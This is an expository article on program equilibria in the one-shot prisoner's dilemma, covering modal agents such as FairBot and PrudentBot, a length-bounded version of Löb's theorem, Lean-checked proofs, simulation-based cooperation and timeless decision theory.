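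LaVictoire found this interesting but still thought that a good decision theory should cooperate with FairBot. The explanation of why ADTBot and FairBot defect seems mathematically right to me, but it doesn't help ADTBot's owner, who gets 0 while PrudentBot's owner gets 2.

### Why no program is best against everyone

For any program a player submits, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one, so no program can be the best reply to every possible opponent. Modal agents can't single out a program by its text, so Barasz and colleagues asked whether PrudentBot might at least be the best modal agent. They found three obstacles.

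*TrollBot* cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot scores 2 against it, while PrudentBot, FairBot and DefectBot all score 0. Arbital leaves it as an exercise whether TrollBot cooperates with itself. It doesn't, because it cooperates with DefectBot only at world 0, and so cooperates with its copy at worlds 0 and 1 but defects from world 2 onward. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Any choice a program makes, however sensible, can therefore lower its payoff against some other program.

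*JustBot* causes trouble even if we set aside this kind of punishment and define "best" only by whether a program makes the right move in each match. JustBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so it makes the same moves as FairBot against every opponent. But JustBot, unlike FairBot, can be exploited. It will cooperate with a program that cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot, and that program will defect against it and earn 3. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents have to treat JustBot and FairBot alike.

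The last obstacle is a family of programs called *WaitFairBot*, one for each number K. WaitFairBot defects at every world up to K, just as DefectBot does, and then acts like a FairBot that searches in PA+K. Barasz and colleagues state, with a proof sketch, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. A modal agent checks only finitely many worlds, and when K is large enough, WaitFairBot acts like DefectBot at all of them. A FairBot that searches in PA+(K+1) does cooperate with the WaitFairBot for that K, but mutual cooperation fails again at a larger K.

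A reader of the announcement added *UnfairBot*, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X defects against it. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. All boxed sentences are true at world 0, so a modal agent makes the same move there against every opponent. FairBot cooperates only if that move is cooperation, while UnfairBot cooperates only if it is defection.

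PrudentBot might still be the best program in some weaker sense. Barasz and colleagues left that question open, and a commenter on the Arbital page concludes that the evidence is against any deeply useful notion of "best". Barasz and colleagues do argue that PrudentBot is good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some programs ignore their opponents and others respond to predictions about them, but a TrollBot or a JustBot is unlikely to arise naturally. They say they don't know how to formalize this assumption about the population of opponents.

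### Is it right to exploit CooperateBot?

PrudentBot's advantage over FairBot in the table comes entirely from defecting against a program that cooperates with everyone. Many people would count it in FairBot's favour that it cooperates with such a program. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes FairBot as playing fair here rather than playing to win.

Barasz and colleagues reply that people are too easily tempted to think of CooperateBot as a trusting person. They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might cause a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot and the person "cooperates" by going out and infecting people. Nobody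 feels obliged to do that for the virus. In the announcement, LaVictoire makes the same point about rocks that happen not to fall on us. Anything that doesn't predict our actions can be described as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and an agent that made concessions to all the CooperateBots would be making them to much of the natural world.

They attach two conditions to the argument. If a player cares about what happens to the other side, the payoffs should include that concern, and the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. If a virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, it might be worth negotiating with. Both conditions matter far more with people than with viruses, so the example doesn't support exploiting a trusting person.

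There is also a self-interested case for sparing CooperateBot, which is that other programs may respond to how it is treated. One reader of the announcement described a series of programs called *pseudo tit-for-tat*. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level simulates its opponent playing against the level below and copies the opponent's move. The payoffs against the first four levels are:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
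|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A program that defects only against level 0** | 3 | -1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot scores one point more than FairBot at level 0 but two points fewer at every higher level. The program in the last row avoids most of this loss, but still finishes two points behind FairBot because the level 1 opponent copies its defection against CooperateBot.

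Another reader simplified the point to two programs, BabyBear and MamaBear. BabyBear can be any program, and MamaBear cooperates with a player if and only if that player cooperates with BabyBear. If BabyBear is CooperateBot, a player who cooperates with it loses 1 point compared with defecting, but gains 2 points from mutual cooperation with MamaBear. Cooperating with BabyBears therefore scores more overall if there is more than one MamaBear for every two BabyBears. LaVictoire accepted that pseudo tit-for-tat was a good example of an opponent that punishes a player for playing correctly against others. He was still content to defect against all levels unless he expected the higher ones to be more common than CooperateBots, which he thought occurred naturally.

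Both sides agree that defecting against CooperateBot gives the higher payoff in a single match if nobody is watching and the player doesn't care about CooperateBot's welfare. They disagree mostly about who the other players are, and the proof that PrudentBot is unexploitable doesn't show how many of them are MamaBears.

### Proposed replacements for the second test

Several people have tried to replace the test against DefectBot with something less arbitrary. Their proposals appear in forum posts and comments, and most have not been checked closely.

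*Yet More Modal Combat* proposes a program with a weak proof system and a strong one. The program cooperates if only the strong system proves that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. The idea is that CooperateBot's cooperation is easier to prove than a more discerning opponent's. The program never checks how the opponent plays against anyone else. The program's author worried that a real opponent that found a DefectBot where it expected another player might investigate the anomaly instead of playing the game. A commenter replied that this problem doesn't arise in the formal model, where the test only checks what the opponent does in a different match.

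With PA as the weak system and PA+1 as the strong one, two copies of this program cooperate. They defect at world 0, because the weak test counts as passed there, and cooperate from world 1 on. Another commenter noticed that the program and a FairBot that uses PA both defect, as the rank-0 theorem requires. The author hoped for cooperation with FairBots that use stronger systems, but an unlimited search in the weak system prevents that too. If such a FairBot found a proof and cooperated, the weak system could verify that proof and so prove that FairBot cooperates, and the program would defect.

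*SharkBot* comes from a comment on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*. The commenter thought the important question was whether the opponent would keep cooperating with SharkBot itself if SharkBot provably defected. SharkBot starts from the Payor version of FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It adds the condition that provable defection might lead the opponent to defect. The commenter expected SharkBot to cooperate with itself and FairBot, and to exploit more unresponsive programs than PrudentBot does.

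Another participant warned that this would run into trouble in provability logic, and checking the worlds confirms it. "It might be that..." means that no proof rules it out, but at world 0 everything is provable. SharkBot's extra condition is therefore false at world 0, and SharkBot defects there against every opponent. PA can't prove that SharkBot cooperates with anyone, so FairBot defects against it, and two SharkBots defect against each other. From world 1 on, "SharkBot provably cooperates" is false, which makes "if SharkBot provably cooperates, FairBot cooperates" automatically true. SharkBot then cooperates with FairBot from world 2 on while FairBot defects, so SharkBot gets -1, which is even worse than its result against itself.

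The post's author suggested a more symmetrical version that cooperates if it can prove both that its provable cooperation implies the opponent's cooperation and that its provable defection implies the opponent's defection. He later concluded that this version was probably fatally flawed. At world 0 everything is provable, including the program's defection, yet FairBot cooperates there, so the second implication fails and both programs end up defecting. Assuming that PA is consistent in the actual match doesn't help, because the assumption has to hold inside the hypothetical match. He wrote that this gave him some intuition for why the original PrudentBot needs PA+1.

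### Other games

PrudentBot depends on the prisoner's dilemma having one obvious cooperative outcome. Barasz and colleagues point out that similar programs for other games would turn any finite game into a problem of coordination or bargaining, but wouldn't show how to solve it. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* works through some cases.

In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The game has no equilibrium when players choose modal agents, even if they choose them at random, because for any finite set of modal agents, some modal agent beats them all. At each world, that agent makes the move that would have beaten its opponent's move at the world below. After enough worlds, both agents' moves stop changing, so it wins. A player who randomises over infinitely many agents must still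 put nearly all the probability on some finite set, so the other player can win almost every time. An equilibrium does exist if the agents themselves can randomise, because each can toss a fair coin.

A second case is a dilemma with a very high payoff for exploiting a cooperator. If that payoff were 7 instead of 3 and the others stayed the same, a fair lottery over who exploits whom would give each player an average of 3. Two PrudentBots would still be in equilibrium but would get only 2 each. For a game of this kind, the post constructs an equilibrium in which each player picks a modal agent at random and the two picks determine who exploits whom. It also proves that no equilibrium can give a player more than mutual cooperation does unless the players draw on agents of unlimited rank.

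With three players, even a good agreement may not hold. The post imagines three pirates dividing ten gold coins, where any two who propose the same division can impose it. Whatever the division, some pair could do better by taking the third pirate's share. Reading one another's code doesn't solve this problem, since two modal agents can agree to rob the third as easily as all three can agree to share.

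## Does proof-based cooperation survive limits on computation?

Nobody could run FairBot or PrudentBot as described so far, because their searches never end when no proof exists. A cleverer search wouldn't solve this in general, because provability in PA is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can tell, for every sentence, whether PA proves it. The table of worlds gives answers in finite time, but only for matches between modal agents, and a program that reads source code could face any other program.

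A program that has to produce a move must stop searching at some point. Critch therefore gave FairBot a limit on the length of the proofs it considers. Later papers call the result *DupocBot*, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
DupocBot(k)(X):
    if some proof of at most k characters shows
       "X cooperates with DupocBot(k)":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

DupocBot is unexploitable at every k, because anything it proves is still true. The limit can prevent it from cooperating, though. With k = 10, DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot, because a proof that CooperateBot cooperates won't fit into ten characters. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is ample to prove a fact this simple.

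Two copies of the program cooperate when k is large. This outcome is harder to predict because each step in the proof of Löb's theorem makes the argument longer, and a program that stops at k characters can't use a proof of k + 1. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do, and he reports that nobody, himself included, gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first. In later talks to about 100 graduate students and faculty, around 95% expected the searches to run out and both programs to defect.

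### Löb's theorem with a length limit

The notation □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k characters. Critch counts characters rather than lines because a single line could be too long for any computer to store. His theorem concerns a sentence p(k) that mentions a number k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy".

**Bounded Löb's theorem.** Let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If PA proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold K such that PA proves p(k) for every k > K.

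If PA can prove that p(k) is true whenever p(k) has a proof within the limit f(k), then PA can prove p(k) for all sufficiently large k. Critch's theorem also covers other proof systems that can express computable functions, write numbers compactly and use abbreviations.

How fast f must grow depends on E(n), the number of characters PA needs to prove that a given n-character proof in PA exists. f(k) has to outgrow E(c log k) for every constant c. If E(n) is proportional to n, which Critch thinks is reasonable for practical systems, f(k) only has to outgrow log k.

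The logarithm appears because writing k in binary takes about log₂ k digits. One proof of fixed length can cover every k, and applying it to a particular k adds a few lines that name the number. For k = 1,000,000, the name takes 20 digits, while the limit is a million characters.

The proof follows the unlimited one but also keeps track of proof length. Let g be a function that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). Let L(k) be a sentence equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

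1. Suppose that L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
2. PA can prove that this proof exists, using at most E(g(k)) characters.
3. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k), and for large k the total is under f(k).
4. By assumption, p(k) is then true. PA has now shown that p(k) follows from step 1, which is what L(k) states.
5. PA has therefore proved L(k) for all large k, in one proof of fixed length. Naming a particular k adds only about log k characters, so L(k) has a proof that fits within g(k).
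6. The supposition in step 1 is therefore true, and p(k) follows.

For two copies of DupocBot, let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)" and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds. They therefore cooperate and get 2 each when k is above some threshold, though the theorem doesn't give the threshold's value. If k is very small, both copies defect and get 0.

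The two programs can have different code and different limits. Critch proves that they cooperate when both limits are above a common threshold, if each program's limit includes an allowance that grows with the length of its opponent's code. A program needs this allowance because a proof about its opponent has to include the opponent's limit, which might be far larger than the program's own.

### The kinder program does worse

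*CupodBot*, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, can have the same limit. The bounded theorem shows that, for large k, two CupodBots defect against each other, as they do without the limit. CupodBot never exploits anyone, because it defects only when it has proof that its opponent is defecting too. Critch and colleagues report that many readers therefore expect it to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DupocBot.

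Another of their programs, *CIMCIC*, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each makes its cooperation depend on the other's. A short proof that both cooperate can be extended by a few lines into a proof of the conditional that each is looking for, so Löb's theorem applies. CIMCIC and DupocBot cooperate with each other for the same reason.

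Programs can also cooperate without proof that their opponent is certain to cooperate. One version of DupocBot cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q - 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, these figures are 80% and 81%.

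Critch and colleagues also consider companies and other institutions, which can read one another's rules. They suggest that an institution should adopt a policy like DupocBot's before it becomes transparent. Two institutions with policies like CupodBot's might cooperate only because they don't understand each other, and start to defect once they do. The theorems assume reasoners that can represent their own chains of reasoning and count the resources each chain uses, so they apply to institutions only by analogy.

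### Settling a match by swapping the moves

The 2022 paper ends with ten open problems. One is the outcome when DupocBot plays CupodBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they couldn't prove it.

With unlimited searches, the table of worlds determines the outcome of the match. At world 0 everything is provable, so DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. From world 1 on, DupocBot defects because CupodBot defected at world 0, and CupodBot cooperates because DupocBot cooperated there. Another of the ten problems was to find a version of this method that tracks proof lengths.

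The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests an argument from symmetry. That argument could fail because the proof checker might treat the symbols for the two moves differently, so that a fact about cooperation has a shorter proof than the matching fact about defection.

Duclaux and colleagues remove this asymmetry by designing their own proof system. They add two names to PA, one for each move, and an axiom that one name stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. They can then argue as follows:

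1. Take any proof and exchange the two names throughout. The result is also a proof, and it has the same length.
2. Exchange the moves throughout DupocBot's code, including in the sentence it tries to prove. The result is CupodBot's code. The same exchange turns CupodBot into DupocBot.
3. By step 1, the exchange doesn't affect whether a search succeeds. A program with exchanged moves, facing an opponent with exchanged moves, therefore does the opposite of what the original did.
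4. Exchanging the moves in both programs turns "DupocBot against CupodBot" into "CupodBot against DupocBot", which is the same match. So CupodBot must make the opposite move to DupocBot.
5. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. The only remaining possibility is that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

DupocBot therefore earns 3 and CupodBot earns -1 for every k. The argument needs a proof system with this symmetry, so it doesn't determine the outcome of the match for every system that the 2022 paper allows.

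DupocBot defects only when it finds no proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates only when it finds no proof that DupocBot defects. In this match DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so neither program finds a proof within its limit, even though the statement each is trying to prove is true.

### A correction

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper's account of *DIMCID*, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, but once k is large enough, it defects against every opponent.

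Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "If DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is true, because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. DIMCID finds a proof of this conditional and defects. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, so by Löb's theorem it does defect, whatever its opponent is.

CIMCIC uses a similar conditional but avoids the trap. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would make "if CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent cooperates" automatically true, which would lead CIMCIC to cooperate. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so a sound system can't contain such a proof.

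The correction settles another of the open problems. Since DIMCID always defects for large k, DupocBot and DIMCID defect against each other.

### Proving that a search fails

Löb's theorem handles sentences that a proof would make true, but it doesn't help with sentences that are true only because some search fails. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof that its opponent's code is CupodBot's. This search fails against DupocBot, so the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to prove within k characters that another search of up to k characters fails. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether such a short proof exists.

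Some proof searches limited to k characters fail, but proving that they fail takes more than k characters. One example is a program that looks for a proof, of up to k characters, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Finding such a proof would make the program cooperate, so in a sound system there is none within the limit. The search therefore fails and the program defects. If k characters were enough to prove that the search fails, they would also be enough to prove that the program defects, and the program would have found that proof.

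The underlying question is how many symbols a proof system needs to prove that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. It can prove this for any particular n, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the proof must be at least as long as some fixed positive power of n. The *bounded consistency problem*, as Duclaux and colleagues call it, is whether about n symbols are enough.

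PrudentBot's second test runs into this problem, because DupocBot and PrudentBot itself defect against DefectBot only after a failed search. Duclaux and colleagues define a limited PrudentBot that runs both tests in the same proof system with the same k. This answers the open question of whether a limited PrudentBot exists, but they can't determine whether it cooperates with a copy of itself. For the two copies to cooperate, the system would have to prove in about k symbols that no proof of about that length leads to a contradiction.

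The table gives PrudentBot's payoff for large k, with the unlimited version for comparison.

| Opponent | Unlimited search | Limited search, if the proofs of failure are too long | Limited search, if they fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| CIMCIC | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the proofs are too long, PrudentBot does no better against these five opponents than DefectBot would. Duclaux and colleagues assume for their main results that the proofs are too long, then check what changes if they are short enough.

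They also argue that a limited program has no stronger system to move to, only a larger limit, but it isn't clear why. The second test could search in PA+1 for proofs of up to k characters while the first still searched in PA. One fixed argument in PA+1 shows that PA has no proof of DefectBot's cooperation, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters. The rest of the bounded argument then appears to work, so two such PrudentBots would cooperate. If so, the question remains open only for limited programs that use one system for both tests.

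The outcome of the match between CupodBot and CIMCIC also remains open. Critch and colleagues had narrowed it to three possibilities. Duclaux and colleagues show that it depends on two questions, each at least as hard as bounded consistency.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Because these arguments are easy to get wrong, as the DIMCID mistake shows, Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. Their main library covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against a copy of itself. It determines the outcome of 69 pairings and reduces the other nine to questions about proof length. The preprint's evolutionary simulations use these outcomes to set their payoffs.

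Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code over about two months. Lean checks the result whoever wrote it, but a reader still has to judge whether the ten basic definitions describe the intended game.

About 96,000 of those lines prove a single bound on how many characters the system needs to verify a proof of n characters. Critch and colleagues had assumed a bound proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker one, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for Löb's theorem.

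The weaker bound suggests how large k might need to be. Ignoring constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ falls below k only when k is more than about 3 × 10³². The true threshold could be far lower, but this proof does not show that two DupocBots with a limit of a billion characters would cooperate.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues presented a smaller Lean formalisation, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, at a 2026 workshop on AI for mathematics. It covers nine programs, which make 45 pairings. The researchers wrote the proofs by hand and then built a pipeline of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into theorems checked by Lean. The pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 outcomes on its own.

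In all of this work, computers checked proofs about DupocBot but did not run its search. The simplest search tries every string of up to k characters, and even a two-symbol alphabet gives more than 10³⁰ strings of length 100. Duclaux and colleagues call the search impractical and instead prove what the programs would do.

A better search might change this. Critch and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't depend on the order in which a program tries possible proofs. If two DupocBots tried the known proof of their cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But a ready-made proof covers only certain opponents, so the players would again need some coordination in advance. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot could run on an ordinary computer with a smarter search, but left open how much the two programs could then differ.

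### Simulation as a cheaper alternative

Caspar Oesterheld designed a program that needs no proofs, and described it in a paper published in 2019. His *ε-grounded FairBot* works like this:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's code and make the same move.

The first step prevents the endless chain of simulations that two such programs would otherwise start. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the program meets a copy of itself. Each call has a 5% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise makes one further call, so the average chain is 1/0.05 = 20 calls long. The last call cooperates and the earlier ones copy it, so both players cooperate.

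This program has run on a computer. Oesterheld wrote a version in a dialect of Lisp and tested it in a tournament in 2018.

The program cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so DefectBot averages 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points and the program averages -0.05. The program is therefore exploitable in the strict sense, but a player who submits DefectBot gets 0.15 points instead of the 2 available from cooperating. An opponent that cooperates with probability p averages 3ε + p(2 - 3ε). If ε is less than 2/3, this is highest when p is 1, so full cooperation is the best reply. The opponent can't gain by cooperating only in the simulation, because it receives the same input there as in the actual match.

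*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that the ε-grounded program and proof-based programs such as DupocBot and CIMCIC cooperate with each other. Let E be "the ε-grounded program cooperates with DupocBot". If E is provable, DupocBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded program, either immediately or by copying DupocBot's move. PA can therefore prove □E → E, and Löb's theorem gives E. The argument for CIMCIC is simpler, because "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" follows directly from the ε-grounded program's code.

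The original PrudentBot doesn't cooperate with the ε-grounded program, because that program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and so fails the second test. Oesterheld's note relaxes the test and requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot then cooperates with the ε-grounded program if θ is at most 1 - ε, which is 0.95 when ε is 0.05. With that change, any two of the four programs cooperate and are in equilibrium, including two of the same kind.

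The note's proofs don't account for limits on proof length, but the ε-grounded program should cause no trouble in PrudentBot's second test. PA can prove, by following the program's code, that it usually defects against DefectBot. This doesn't require proving that any search fails, so the bounded consistency problem doesn't arise in that test.

Simulating an opponent takes little computation only if the opponent's own program does. Against DupocBot, the ε-grounded program has to run DupocBot's whole proof search 95% of the time. If three players each submitted a program that simulated both of the others, the process would usually never end, because every call would lead to 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 further calls on average.

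Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) generalise the program to deal with this. If all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, they can stop simulating at the same depth. They prove a folk theorem for simulation-based programs that share randomness in this way. For programs without shared randomness, they characterise a narrower range of equilibria and show that simulation can't achieve everything Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can.

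## How does timeless decision theory arrive at cooperation?

FairBot and PrudentBot are programs that players submit before the game begins, whereas timeless decision theory is for a player who has nothing to submit and must simply choose a move. It turns an older argument, that people who reason alike will reach the same answer, into a procedure for calculating expected utility.

### Hofstadter's letter

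The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried out Rapoport's argument on his friends. He reported the results in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He wrote to twenty people and asked each for a single move, to be played against each of the other nineteen. For each pairing, the magazine would pay $3 each to two cooperators and $1 each to two defectors. A defector who met a cooperator would get $5, and the cooperator would get nothing. If all twenty cooperated, they would get $57 each, and if all defected, $19 each. Hofstadter asked them not to consult anyone.

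He expected a majority to cooperate. Instead, fourteen people defected and six cooperated, so each defector received $43 and each cooperator $15.

Several defectors gave the dominance argument. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on cooperation in the repeated game, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Some cooperators had reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's argument. Chris Morgan tossed a coin, and Charles Brenner didn't want to go on record as a defector.

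Scott Buresh, who defected, came closer. He assumed that the others thought as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that six or seven people would cooperate. He then worked out that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating. Hofstadter replied that if the others thought like Buresh, they would also make this last calculation.

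Like Howard after him, Hofstadter compared the choice to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 correctly will both get 39, and neither influences the other. If reason alone settles what to do in the dilemma, all rational players will reach the same answer. They will then get $57 each if they cooperate and $19 each if they defect, so a rational player cooperates. Hofstadter thought this held even if the other players' answers were already on the table in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 will now expect the other children to have written 39, even though her correction has no effect on their answers.

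To be *superrational* in Hofstadter's sense, players must be rational, rely on one another's rationality, rely on the others relying on it, and so on. His friends did not meet this condition. He considered them about equally bright, but they reached different answers.

Even a little doubt about the other players can undermine the argument, as Hofstadter saw in a game that his friend Bob Wolf invented. Twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player who suspects that one other person might waver has begun to waver too, and can infer that everybody else is wavering for the same reason. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that clever players would be more prone to it than slow ones.

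Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality. The researcher Abram Demski infers one principle from Hofstadter's examples, that in a symmetric game you should reason as if you controlled the other player's policy. This principle doesn't explain what to do when the other player is only somewhat similar to you, or why such reasoning isn't magical thinking.

### Two calculators and one product

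In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) analyzes the problem with causal graphs. Each node stands for something that could turn out in different ways, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. He argues that the usual graphs leave out a kind of dependence that isn't causal.

Alex Altair's later paper *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* illustrates this with two imaginary ancient multiplying machines, one built by Mayan engineers and the other by Chinese cartographers. The two groups have never been in contact, but both happen to enter 758,439 and 990,452. Someone who hasn't worked out the product might give a 50% chance that its third digit is odd. If the Chinese machine then shows an odd third digit, the Mayan machine must show one too.

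An ordinary causal graph has no arrow between the machines, so their results are independent in the graph and the Mayan digit still has a 50% chance of being even. Adding a common physical cause doesn't change this. Once we know that both machines work, their results are again independent in the graph, because learning more about how they came to work doesn't change what we expect them to display.

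Yudkowsky solves this by adding a *logical node*, which stands for the product as a mathematical fact. Arrows run from this node to both displays, so seeing one display gives information about the product and therefore about the other display. The displays remain separate nodes because one machine might be faulty.

### The procedure

A player deciding what to do is also carrying out a computation whose result is not yet known. Timeless decision theory represents that result with a logical node. Suppose that Row faces an exact copy with the same information. Row then reasons as follows:

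1. Draw the causal graph. The copying process affects how both players are disposed to act, each player's disposition affects that player's move, and the two moves determine the payoffs.
2. Add a logical node for the output of the computation that Row is using to make this decision.
3. Draw an arrow from that node to every place where the computation runs. Here there are two such places, Row's move and the copy's move.
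4. Cut any arrows that lead into the logical node, then set it to "cooperate". Both players cooperate and Row gets 2. Set it to "defect" instead, and both defect and Row gets 0.
5. Choose the output with the higher expected utility, which is cooperation.

Altair describes all three decision theories as applying the same expected utility formula to different graphs. In the table, p is the probability that the copy cooperates.

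| Theory | What Row supposes | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Row's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Only Row's own move changes | 3p - 1 | 3p | Defect |
| Evidential | Row learns which move it makes | 2 | 0 | Cooperate |
| Timeless | The computation's output changes wherever it runs | 2 | 0 | Cooperate |

The timeless calculation is closer to the causal one than its result suggests. Both set a node and ignore whatever normally influences it, but they differ in which node a decision sets. Altair calls the logical nodes an addendum to causal decision theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses a dilemma between twins to show subtleties in the definition of causality.

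A causal decision theorist can object that the output of an abstract computation is a mathematical fact, which nobody can cause. Yudkowsky argues that on a large class of problems, causal and evidential decision-makers would choose to imitate a timeless one if they could. But a causal decision theorist can accept this, just as they can submit CliqueBot, and still think defecting is rational for someone who is already playing.

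Timeless decision theory recommends defecting against both CooperateBot and DefectBot. Neither runs Row's computation, so step 3 adds no arrow to their moves, and Row gains a point by defecting against either.

The shared computation can also output a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed move. If two copies each cooperate with probability p and randomize independently, each gets 2p on average, so certain cooperation is best. Hofstadter reached the same conclusion for his payoffs. Certain cooperation may no longer be best when the temptation payoff is large. If that payoff is 7 instead of 3, each copy gets 6p - 4p² on average, which is highest at p = 0.75. Each then averages 2.25, compared with 2 from certain cooperation.

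### How it differs from evidential decision theory

Evidential and timeless decision theory agree about the copy, but they can disagree when a common cause produces a correlation. Philosophers often use the "smoking lesion", an imaginary condition that causes both a liking for cigarettes and cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky works through Solomon's problem, which has the same structure. Altair uses the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* instead, because people find it hard to forget that smoking causes cancer.

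In his example, an agent believes that infection makes people more likely to adore cats and causes unpleasant symptoms. Adoring cats is slightly enjoyable and doesn't cause infection. Suppose adoring cats adds 1 to the agent's utility and having symptoms subtracts 100. Suppose also that 30% of people who adore cats have symptoms, compared with 10% of other people and 20% of people overall.

An evidential calculation gives 1 - 30 = -29 for adoring cats and -10 for not adoring them, so the agent avoids cats. But avoiding them doesn't remove the parasite. The timeless graph has no arrow from the agent's computation to the infection, because the parasite isn't running that computation. The agent's chance of symptoms is 20% either way, so adoring cats is worth -19 and avoiding them is worth -20.

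The example is more complicated if the parasite affects how the agent decides. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* deals with this by having the agent treat the initial state of its own computation as known. The agent can then account for its fondness for cats before it considers any action, and it draws no further conclusions about the parasite from the action.

Evidential decision theorists have a similar defence, the "tickle defence", associated with the philosopher Ellery Eells. An agent who notices a fondness for cats already has the bad news, so acting on that fondness provides no more. If this works, the evidential agent adores cats too, and the case no longer separates the theories. The tickle defence fails if the agent can't observe its own preferences, but according to the same post, such an agent is outside timeless decision theory as formulated.

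The difference also matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Row and Column attended the same school, which made some pupils more cooperative than others, but they now decide by unrelated methods. If Row puts Column's chance of cooperating at 70% given that Row cooperates and 30% given that Row defects, evidential decision theory favours cooperation, as before, but timeless decision theory favours defection because Column isn't running Row's computation.

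### When the match is uncertain

Row will rarely know whether the opponent runs the same computation. Let r now be the probability that it does. If it doesn't, suppose that the opponent cooperates with probability p, whatever Row does. The two moves are then worth:

- **Cooperate:** 2r + (1 - r)(3p - 1)
- **Defect:** (1 - r)(3p)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2r - (1 - r), or 3r - 1, so cooperation has the higher expected payoff when r is more than 1/3. By cooperating, Row loses 1 point for certain and gains 3 points with probability r. If the loss is c and the possible gain is b, the condition is r > c/b.

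If p is 0.2, for example, and r is 0.5, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 0.3. If r falls to 0.2, cooperating is worth 0.08 and defecting 0.48. Here p affects how much Row earns but not which move is better, because cooperating lowers Row's score by 1 point whatever the opponent does. With Hofstadter's payoffs, p also affects which move is better. The threshold for r rises from 1/3 if unmatched opponents always defect to 1/2 if they always cooperate.

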